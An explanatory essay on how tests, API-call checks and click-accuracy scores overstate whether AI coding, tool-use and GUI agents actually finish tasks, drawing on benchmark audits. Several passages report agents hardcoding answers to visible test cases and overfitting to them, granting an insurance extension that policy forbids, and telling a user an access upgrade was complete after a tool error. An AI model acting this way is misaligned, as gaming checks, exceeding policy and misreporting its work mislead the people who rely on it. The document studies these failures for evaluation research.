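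The main caveat is that each agent submitted only once, whereas a human contributor whose patch gets a request for changes reads the comments and tries again. METR explicitly does not claim that agents cannot produce mergeable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. The result is best read as a measure of how much a SWE-bench score overstated what a maintainer would accept on the first attempt.

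That overstatement can be large when people convert scores into other units. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

### What was missing from patches that passed

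METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, looked more closely at what remains to be done. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The tasks were much bigger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study's sample. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge.

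Of the pull requests behind the "none of 15" result, 11 failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence about passing tests as a proxy for a finished task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. Only one had a fault in its core functionality.

In this small sample, the tests were a fair guide to whether the main logic worked, but they did not reliably show whether the work was finished. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing pull request mergeable, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so a private script or a prototype would probably need less work after passing its tests.

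### Tests that fail correct solutions

Tests can also be too strict, as many in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

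The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams to show the types that programmers have written in their code. The developer who fixed it created a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check any behaviour.

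In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description didn't mention. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with the same function. The benchmark's description includes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed the tests.

About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed even if all the tasks outside the audit are sound. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks had errors. Such errors matter more as models improve. When agents solve 30% of the tasks, most failures are real. But the best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of the audit, so flawed tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

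In the METR study, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one of the issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because the two measure different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could fail a valid solution. METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches, and a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair.

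Unfair tests also reward memorization if a model has seen the answers. The SWE-bench fixes are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one Django task, the tests require a new option called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. A model that solved the problem without having seen the original fix would probably fail these tests.

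OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized parts of the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed less affected.

The best pass rate on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit, in which AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI put the figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company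 that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This may be partly because tasks were broken in both directions. Some had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforce, so correct solutions could fail. Others had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The human reviewers chose insufficient test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the overall score, as with the imperfect grader in the earlier example.

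The audits show that in a sizeable minority of tasks, a correct patch can fail the developers' tests, although *SWE-ABS* describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A low score therefore doesn't put a firm upper limit on success, as it would if the tests were a nested proxy like compilation.

### Migrations that pass before any work is done

An agent can't pass SWE-bench by leaving the code unchanged, because the original code always fails the fail-to-pass tests. Some coding tasks can't have such tests. When an agent migrates a working program to a different technology, such as from C to Rust, the program's behaviour must stay the same, so every correct test of that behaviour already passes before the agent begins.

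Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this problem blindness. Let R be the original repository and T any set of tests built by recording what R does. The share of T that R passes is then always

rate(R; T) = 1

An agent that returns R unchanged gets a full score. Adding more tests doesn't help, because R passes those too, so the benchmark needs some other evidence that the migration took place.

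Hong and colleagues set 20 migrations of real open-source projects, including SQLite, a widely used database, and graded each run in three stages. The first is a migration audit, in which a language model reads the old and new code and answers specific questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. In the second stage, the run must pass all of its task's fixed behavioural tests, which number more than 130,000 across the 20 tasks. In the third, six AI agents each spend an hour looking for something that the original program does and the new one doesn't. To fail a run, an agent has to produce a test that passes on the original, fails on the migrated version and gives the same result three times.

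Eight models at various settings made 520 runs. The first two stages divided them as follows:

| | Passed all fixed tests | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the migration audit | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Failed the migration audit | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 118 | 402 | 520 |

The six agents found a counterexample for 60 of the 88 runs that passed both stages. The remaining 28 runs, 5.4% of the total, count as successes.

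A benchmark with only the fixed tests would have reported 118 successes, or 22.7%. Ninety of those are false passes under the full procedure: 30 runs without a genuine migration and 60 with a behavioural difference that the tests missed. These 90 runs make up 76% of the runs that passed the tests, but only 18% of the runs that failed overall. The fixed tests rejected most of the failed runs, but so many runs failed that most of the passes were still wrong.

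Some of the 30 runs in the lower left of the table did real migration work. In the migration of cmark, a text-formatting library, five runs translated the C code into Rust almost line by line, whereas some submissions in the benchmark just copied the old code under a new file name or wrapped it in a thin layer of new code. The five cmark runs met seven of the eight audit criteria. They failed the one that requires a real Rust design because they kept C's manual memory management, the main thing the move to Rust was supposed to remove. Someone who wanted safer code would be right to reject these translations, but "unmigrated" is a harsher label for them than "incomplete".

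The audit appears reliable. Two software researchers independently judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model's verdict on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model's verdict was stricter, and almost all of those runs failed the behavioural tests anyway.

The final count of 28 depends more on how the evaluators searched. Two of the six agents ran Claude Opus 5, and each found counterexamples to more than half of the submissions, while the other four each found them for between 22% and 26%. Without those two, the benchmark would have accepted 46 runs instead of 28. Some of the differences the agents found are very small. In ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, an upload request with one extra space in a header reached a different part of the program after the migration. Most users would never notice, but the instruction was to preserve the behaviour exactly, and some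 program may depend on the original behaviour.

### Average checks passed and strict success

Many of the failed migrations came close. Among the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen runs failed exactly one test. In a rewrite of a web application, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 tests and failed the same one. That test checks whether the home page redirects to a slightly different address, as it does on the original site. The new versions lack this redirect, which breaks existing bookmarks and shared links.

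Such a run would score 99.995% on the average of checks passed but zero under strict success. The two measures can also rank models differently.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GameASG-Bench*, report both for 47 tasks in which an agent builds a complete browser game from a written specification. One set of checks inspects the source code. Another plays the game in a browser, by clicking, dragging and examining what changes. Strict success requires every source check to pass, along with every browser check that covers a basic or core requirement. These are four of the nine agents they tested:

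| Model | Average browser checks passed | Games with strict success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 26 of 47 (55.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 24 of 47 (51.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.3% | 18 of 47 (38.3%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed more checks on average than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer games. As with the migrated applications, this can happen when one agent's failed checks are spread across many games and the other's are concentrated in a few.

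The same reasoning explains why strict success is so much lower than the average. A game has about 21 required checks, and GPT-6 Astra passed about 95% of them. If its failures had been scattered at random, roughly 35% of games (0.95²¹) would have had no failures. The actual share was 55%, so the failures were concentrated in fewer games than chance would produce.

A single failed check can mean that a game is unplayable. GPT-6 Astra's version of a restaurant game called *Diner Dasher* passed all the source checks and most of the browser checks, but dragging with a real mouse or finger did nothing, so nobody could serve a customer. Other failures can be trivial, because most of the source checks search the code for an expected pattern of text, which a working game may not contain. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's 47 games failed at least one source check, and some of them may have played well.

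The three-game difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could also be luck, since each agent attempted each game only once. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two scaffolds, it finished 18 games in each, but only ten were the same. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 is better at building games, though it is good evidence that the two measures can disagree.

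### When the agent can practise on the tests

SWE-bench hides its tests, but in ordinary work an agent often has some tests or examples and can keep revising until they pass. Its score on them then partly measures how well it has fitted its work to those examples. Similarly, the cloud templates described earlier came to deploy reliably after many rounds of error messages but still contained the wrong resources.

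Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, measured how much difference this makes. They asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or one that answers questions about documents. In the ten "Creation" tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written description of what the customer needs and two example cases. It can submit its work on the examples for a score and feedback. When it finishes, the evaluators freeze the agent it built and run that agent on six new cases. A model judge scores each run from 0 to 100, with partial credit, against a list of requirements drawn from the description.

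Five models made 50 Creation runs in total. Eleven of those runs ended development with a score of at least 90 on the example cases, but they averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

One of the 11 had written the answers to its two example cases directly into the code. The failure was usually less blatant. The new cases deliberately cover parts of the description that the examples leave out, so an agent could work honestly on the examples and still ignore much of what the customer had asked for. The 9.9 figure therefore reflects both unfinished requirements and overfitting, which means fitting the work to the visible cases at the expense of others. Either way, the customer gets code that doesn't do everything the description asked for.

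The researchers traced 270 runs of the delivered programs on new cases, and 157 failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Reading the code would not have revealed this, because a model that reviewed the source code for quality gave nearly the same average rating to programs that went on to score zero (44.2) as to those that scored above zero (45.8), leaving aside the weakest model.

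Overfitting shows more clearly in the five "Optimization" tasks, where the agent improves an existing program. The researchers draw the visible and hidden cases for these tasks from the same pool, so the hidden cases are no harder on average. The chosen versions improved by 13.1 points on the visible cases and by 1.8 points on the hidden ones. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave separate instructions for each category it had seen. Its program gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 points on the hidden ones.

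In an experiment on two of the Creation tasks, going from no example cases to two raised the average hidden score by about 30 points, but going from two to four did not improve it further. Wang and colleagues also repeated all ten Creation tasks, this time allowing two and a half times as long for each case and requiring the delivered agent to keep a record of its run. No run reached the new time limit. The average score was 70.3 at the end of development and 31.5 on the hidden cases.

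## Do correct API calls mean the job was done?

An agent that handles refunds or hotel bookings usually works through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that a piece of software accepts from other programs. Each request, or call, consists of a function name and some arguments, such as the order and item numbers for a refund. The software returns a result or an error.

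Coding benchmarks could use the tests that developers already write for their code. Tasks such as issuing a refund have no such tests, and the early benchmarks for tool use graded the API calls themselves.

### Matching a call and executing it

BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard described earlier, grades many calls by matching them against a reference call. *UniACE* (2026) restates the leaderboard's rules as instructions for a model judge. Function and argument names must match exactly, so Get_Weather does not count as get_weather.

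Matching takes little work because the calls don't have to be run. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the method can easily scale to thousands of functions. Matching is also a fair test when the request contains everything the call needs. For example, if a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo and the only weather function takes a city and a date, there is only one right call.

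The other way is to execute the call and check that it returns without an error. The call that refunded the rug instead of the lamp would pass this test. Matching would catch the mistake, provided the reference contains the lamp's item number.

The first widely used benchmarks relied on these two methods. API-Bank appeared in 2023, and ToolBench covered more than 16,000 real APIs. According to Li and colleagues, API-Bank, ToolBench and BFCL focus on whether the model picks the right tool, fills in the arguments and produces a call that executes. In ToolBench and the early BFCL, the user gave all the necessary information in one opening instruction.

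### Two ways to misjudge a longer task

Real requests usually leave out something the agent needs to know. A customer who wants a refund for a lamp may have bought two lamps in different orders, and the agent has to find out which one they mean. If the customer means the newer lamp but the agent picks the older order, the call is still well formed, the order exists and the shop's software issues the refund. A grader that only checks whether calls execute would pass this run, even though the agent refunded the wrong order.

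Comparing the whole run with a reference trajectory would catch the wrong order but would also reject other valid routes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. If a test requires four calls in a fixed sequence, an agent fails when it skips an unnecessary profile lookup or repeats a lookup after a temporary fault, even if it adds the request to the booking.

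An evaluator could list more acceptable sequences, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the task. Checking the records at the end removes the need for such a list.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures now

BFCL has moved in this direction. The first version, online by March 2024 (Willison, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, 2024), graded single calls by tree matching. According to Berkeley's documentation, the second version added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth added web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to formatting.

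These additions now make up most of the score. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists the weights as 40% for the "agentic" tests, 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for "hallucination" and two sets of single calls. A model that was perfect in the three 10% categories and failed everything else would score 30%. The weighting matters because single calls have become easy. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can be close to the maximum on one of the single-call sets while failing the multi-turn categories.

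*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) examines the March 2026 release of the code that grades the multi-turn conversations. The leaderboard uses four variants of the 200 conversations, which run on simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. The grader keeps two copies of each service, one operated by the model and one by the reference calls. A turn passes if the two copies have the same visible state and every result that the reference calls returned also appears somewhere among the model's results so far.

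This is less strict than matching a sequence. The model can make extra calls without penalty, as long as they leave the visible state correct. But the second condition still depends on the reference calls. If those calls list a folder's contents before moving a file, a model that moves the file without listing the folder fails, even though everything ends up in the right place.

The grader also doesn't check some of the state, such as the file system's current folder, which is a private variable. If the model moves to the wrong folder, the grader detects the mistake only when a later call exposes it.

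The user's lines are scripted in advance, so nobody answers if the model asks a question. A model that stops to ask makes no call in that turn, and it fails if the reference includes one. An agent that asks before deleting a file therefore fails the turn, while the shop in the earlier refund example expects its agent to get the customer's confirmation first. *CAREFUL-Bench* classifies 342 of the 1,142 reference calls (30%) in the basic variant as destructive. For a company that wants cautious agents, this part of the leaderboard score could favor the wrong models.

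### Comparing the database with a goal

τ-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, took a simpler approach in 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model, reads the company's policy and uses tools that look up or change records. The designers annotate each task with the changes that should happen, which determine what the database should contain at the end. The score for a run is

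r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Both are otherwise 0.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer is instructed to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each option would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the water bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any information in any order. An agent that swapped the two amounts would also pass, because the grading program searches the messages only for the digits.

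The method requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. If the customer's instructions didn't mention a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and a correct run could end with a database that doesn't match the expected one. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking the tasks with low success rates. τ-bench still has grading flaws. For example, an agent can pass some tasks with an empty response.

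Yao and colleagues also say that passing might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. For example, an agent that processes the return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. τ-bench supports additional checks on actions and messages, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the main score excludes them for most tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes another benchmark, ToolSandbox, that checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events.

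When τ-bench appeared, GPT-4o was one of the best models at calling functions, but it completed only about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues traced its failures to trouble reasoning over the database, following unfamiliar rules and handling more than one request at a time. A test of single calls would have measured very little of these abilities.

### Testing the state without fixing all of it

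AppWorld, also from 2024, grades the final state with a set of tests instead of a single goal database. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, with records for about 100 people. Each of its 750 tasks has human-written assertions about the database, such as that a certain payment exists, and all of them must hold at the end of the run.

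Tests of this kind can accept several different endings, which a single goal database can't. But their designers have to anticipate everything that could go wrong, because assertions catch only the errors they cover, while a comparison with a goal database rejects any unexpected change. If the tests checked only that the right person received a payment, an agent that also paid someone else would pass. AppWorld's tests therefore also check for collateral changes, a feature that Li and colleagues single out as notable.

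On tasks as long as AppWorld's, accuracy on single API calls is a poor measure of whether an agent finishes the job. *TabAgent* (2026) reports an average of 42.5 API calls per task in the normal test set and a maximum of 244. If errors are independent and never recovered from, an agent that gets each call right 99% of the time would complete about 65% of tasks of average length (0.99^42.5), and one that gets each call right 95% of the time would complete about 11%. Real agents do recover from many errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show how a small difference in call accuracy can become a large difference in completed tasks.

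### ThinkingBox's tasks and checks

The refund example comes from ThinkingBox, a Microsoft sandbox with 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations: an electronics shop, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential support cases but invented all the people and records. A hotel task typically needs nine actions and comes with a 3,684-word policy.

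According to Microsoft's post, the sandbox gives each attempt its own session, with separate copies of the company's systems, so that many attempts can run at once. The agent can reach the records only through its permitted tools.

The main check compares the final database with the goal database. The sandbox reduces each to a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the data changes. If the hashes differ, the program reports which fields are wrong, what is missing and what shouldn't be there. In the quiet-room task, the guest's preference must be on the booking, and the support ticket must record the right resolution. In the 30 tasks where the closing message counts, a model judge also answers a narrow question about it, such as whether the agent said the room preference depended on availability.

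Before accepting a task, reviewers confirmed that an agent that did nothing would fail it. They also removed tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which makes grading less ambiguous but leaves out a common kind of office work.

Each model attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 at 66.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 65.4%. Repeated success was much rarer. Results also varied between companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 completing 69% of the shop tasks but only 8% of the insurance tasks.

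### An extension that the policy forbids

An agent can fail a task even when all of its API calls succeed. In one insurance task, a customer named Maria Rodriguez is seven days late with a $210 payment and asks for an extension. The agent looks up her customer record and her policy, which is in its grace period. It finds that she is a "Preferred" customer with no fraud warning, and it checks the amount due. It then asks for her date of birth to confirm her identity.

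Next, the agent retrieves her payment history, which shows two extensions or similar arrangements in the past 12 months. Two is the maximum for a Preferred customer, so the agent should refuse a third. Instead, it opens a support ticket, notes the two earlier arrangements in it and grants a third. It then marks the ticket as solved and tells the customer she has until 15 October to pay.

All eight of the agent's calls returned without an error. The function for granting extensions exists, the policy number is correct and the new date is valid. A grader that checks only whether calls execute would pass the run. A person who reads only the closing message might pass it too, since the message is polite, specific and consistent with the records. The database check fails the run because the goal state contains no third arrangement.

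Whether a mistake like this produces an error depends on how the company built its tools. If the billing system had enforced the limit, the call would have failed and the log would have shown it. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance itself. So an executable-call score partly measures how many of the company's rules its tools enforce.

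The check in the insurance task can also miss mistakes because it examines only the records. An agent that correctly refused the extension but never asked for the date of birth would presumably pass.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four categories. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures were tool-usage failures, in which the agent met an error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover. In 10.3%, the agent's changes to the records went through but were wrong, as in the insurance example. In 7.0%, the agent gave the customer an incomplete or contradictory answer, and in 2.9%, it looked things up but never made the required change. Microsoft's August post gives somewhat different figures, from an earlier analysis of 12 models.

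Call logs can therefore reveal failures. In one of the bank's tasks, an employee wants an upgrade from read-only to write access. The agent tries to grant the new access, and the tool returns an error because the employee already has access to that application. The agent should have removed the old permission first. The log shows the error and no further calls, yet the agent tells the employee that the upgrade is complete.

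The 10.3% figure probably underestimates how often agents make wrong changes. Li and colleagues gave each run a single label and checked for tool errors first, so a run with both an unrecovered error and a wrong refund counts only as a tool-usage failure. In a separate analysis of 12 models, 43.3% of the failed runs left something in the records that shouldn't have been there, such as a duplicate ticket.

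The share also depends on the kind of work. Wrong updates made up 29.9% of failures in the insurance tasks and 3.5% in the hotel tasks. One possible reason, based on the insurance example, is that the insurance tools carry out changes that the written policy forbids.

Some failures are minor from the customer's point of view. In one shop task, a customer asks about the status of a ticket for a missing package. The agent finds the ticket and describes it accurately, and the customer replies, "Thanks, that solves it." The run still fails because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold, which the shop's policy requires while the carrier investigates.

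### Failed runs that looked finished

The same 12-model analysis measured how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. Of its 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed the database and message checks. Li and colleagues checked the failed runs for three deliberately weak signs of completion, each including the one before.

| Sign of completion | Failed runs that show it | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
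| The agent ended the conversation properly | 67,763 | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

A grader based on the third sign would pass 67% of failed runs (a = 0.67 in the earlier notation). Since 34.4% of the runs actually succeeded, false passes would make up 44.1% of all runs. If every successful run also showed the sign, the reported success rate would be 78.5%. At least 56% of the runs that passed would be false passes.

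About 80% of failures involve an unrecovered tool problem, yet 67% of failures end without an error in the last response. This is mainly because the error often comes in the middle of the run. An agent may fail to find a record, continue anyway and finish with a call that closes the ticket without an error. An unsuccessful lookup may also return an empty list instead of an error. The two figures also cover slightly different sets of models.

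A stricter grader could fail any run with an error anywhere in its log. But agents often hit an error, correct the call and complete the task, so this grader would produce many false fails. The number of errors is also a poor guide to which agent is better:

| Model | Runs that passed | Average tool errors per run | Wrong updates, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.68 | 2.0% |
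| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.98 | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.10 | 1.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.72 | 8.2% |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 1.35 | 27.8% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 1.81 | 14.4% |

The older o3-pro made fewer errors per run than Claude Opus 5 but completed less than a third as many tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 made the fewest errors, averaging 0.99 per run, but passed 0.19% of its runs. It also made the fewest calls, and an agent that attempts less has fewer chances to make an error.

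Whether an error is harmless or serious depends on whether the agent recovered, which is hard to judge without knowing what the records should contain. Li and colleagues sorted only runs that had already failed the checks. The 79.9% figure is therefore a good reason to read call logs when diagnosing a failure, but it doesn't show that a grader could use the logs to detect failures.

Some agents may have failed tasks because the simulated customer misinformed them. Li and colleagues had two models review 19,390 of the customer's replies, and the models flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory statement. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they sampled. The share of replies flagged ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. The review didn't measure how often such statements caused an agent to fail.

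### Side effects that no call reports

In the insurance example, the agent had the information it needed to refuse. But large companies also have automatic rules that change records in the background, and the response to an API call may not show those changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a working copy of ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, staff access and support requests. The copy had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are automatic procedures that start when certain conditions hold.

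In one example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers their clearance by one level. Their clearance is now too low for some of the equipment, which triggers a second workflow. Both of the agent's calls return a success message.

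Gupta and colleagues scored four models on 50 tasks. The models achieved the goal in 22% to 38% of tasks, but they did so without breaking a constraint in 2% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 32% to 4% when constraints counted.

The models did better when the researchers also showed them, after each call, a log of every change in the database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then completed 30% of the tasks without a violation, and GPT-5.1 went from 2% to 14%. Missing information therefore caused much of the problem, but most tasks still failed when the models had it. Gupta and colleagues built the benchmark around hidden workflows, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often this happens in an ordinary office, but it shows that checking only the requested change can miss serious damage.

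### Lookups that return only part of the answer

Final-state grading can't show whether an agent looked something up correctly, because a lookup leaves the database unchanged. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for cases in which a call appears to succeed but returns incomplete or misleading data without any warning to the agent or the user. For example, a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, which the agent then presents as the full set.

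The researchers examined 15 biological databases and similar resources through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed that 91 were silent failures. They had designed each test around a suspected fault, so this isn't an estimate of how often lookups fail. Most of the faults were outside the agent: 52 in the databases' APIs and 25 in the software that connects those APIs to ToolUniverse. The most common fault was missing data. For example, one API returned an empty field for the organism that a biological model describes, although the database's website showed the organism.

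The agent generally reported obvious problems, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention that its results might be incomplete. A grader that checks whether the call executed, or compares it with a reference call, would miss these failures because the call itself was correct. To catch them, an evaluator has to know the right answer independently and check what the agent told the user, as τ-bench does on a small scale with the two amounts of money.

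## Do correct clicks add up to a finished computer task?

Some agents use a graphical user interface (GUI), as a person would, instead of calling APIs. They receive screenshots and respond with clicks, scrolls and typing. A refund that takes one API call may take a dozen of these actions, so there are many more steps to score.

### Locating, matching and doing

The simplest score measures grounding, the ability to find the right element on a screen. The evaluator gives the model one screenshot and an instruction such as "click the refund button". *SeeClick* (2024) counts a click as correct if it lands inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the button or link. Other evaluators allow a margin. For grounding, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) accepts any click within 14% of the screen's width from the target point. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is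 about 150 pixels in any direction, so a click on a neighbouring button could count as correct.

Step accuracy measures whether the model can decide what to click, which a grounding test decides for it in advance. The offline evaluation described earlier measures this by comparing the model's next action with the one a person took at the same point in a recorded session. Deng, Gu and colleagues defined the usual measures in *Mind2Web* (2023). A step succeeds if the model picks the right element and the right operation, including any text to type, and a task succeeds only if every step does.

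*Bel* (2026) describes a looser scoring script, from an earlier system called GUI-R1, that ignores the type of action. If the model's chosen point is close enough to the recorded one, the step counts as correct even if the model declared the task finished instead of clicking. The script also leaves out steps such as waiting, going back and stopping, although an agent that stops at the wrong moment doesn't finish its task.

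The third method is to let the agent operate a working computer, phone or website and check the result. On the earlier scale of evidence, grounding and step accuracy are at level 1, and checking the final state is at level 4.

### Twenty steps at 95%

The calculation applied earlier to AppWorld's API calls works for clicks too. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, its errors are independent and any error ruins the task, its chance of finishing a 20-step task is

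0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent with high step accuracy can therefore fail most of its tasks, but the calculation predicts poorly how many it will fail. In 100 runs of the 20-step task, 95% step accuracy means 100 wrong steps out of 2,000. If each run contains one of them, every run fails, but if they all occur in five runs, the other 95 succeed. The predicted 36% success rate applies only when errors fall at random. Real errors tend to cluster because some tasks and websites are harder than others, so more runs succeed than the formula predicts.

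The formula also assumes that the evaluator can recognise a correct step, but a recording doesn't cover every valid route. *GUI-Libra* (2026) explains that the true chance of a valid step is the chance of matching the recording plus the chance of choosing another valid action, and that step accuracy measures only the first. A live agent can also recover from a mistake, for instance by closing a menu it opened by accident.

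Recordings can also make agents look better than they are. If the model chooses the wrong menu at step 3, the evaluator marks that step wrong and moves on to the recorded screen for step 4, where the right menu is open. A live agent would still be looking at the wrong menu, perhaps on a screen unlike anything in its training data. Step accuracy therefore measures how well a model continues from screens that a competent person reached, and doesn't test how it handles the consequences of its own mistakes.

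These effects work in opposite directions, so measuring both step accuracy and task completion for the same agents is the only way to tell how misleading step accuracy is.

### Recorded sessions and live websites

Mind2Web contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions each. Paid annotators proposed the tasks and carried them out while a tool saved every page. Deng and colleagues built an agent on the language model Flan-T5. With the largest version they tried, it got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites but completed only 5.2% of the tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed less than 1% of tasks of average length (0.52^7.3), so the errors must have clustered or the successes must have come mainly from short tasks.

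In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested how many of these failures were real. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V to describe the next action from a screenshot and then choose the matching element from a list. They scored four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first against the recordings and then on live websites, where a person watched each run and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They updated details such as flight dates and replaced tasks that the websites no longer supported.

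| Agent | Whole task matches recording | At most one mismatch | Completed on live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Every agent completed more tasks on the live websites than against the recordings, and the ranking changed. FLAN-T5-XL had a higher step accuracy than SeeAct on all three of Mind2Web's test sets, by 2 to 13 percentage points, but it completed 8 live tasks to SeeAct's 34. Training on Mind2Web's recordings probably taught FLAN-T5-XL to do things the way the annotators did. GPT-4 also overtook FLAN-T5-XL on the live websites, but only by four tasks, which could be chance.

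The last row of the table shows the effect of removing grounding errors. A person located each element the model described, so the agent clicked the correct match. This raised live success from 37.8% to 51.1%, but nearly half the tasks still failed because the model chose the wrong action.

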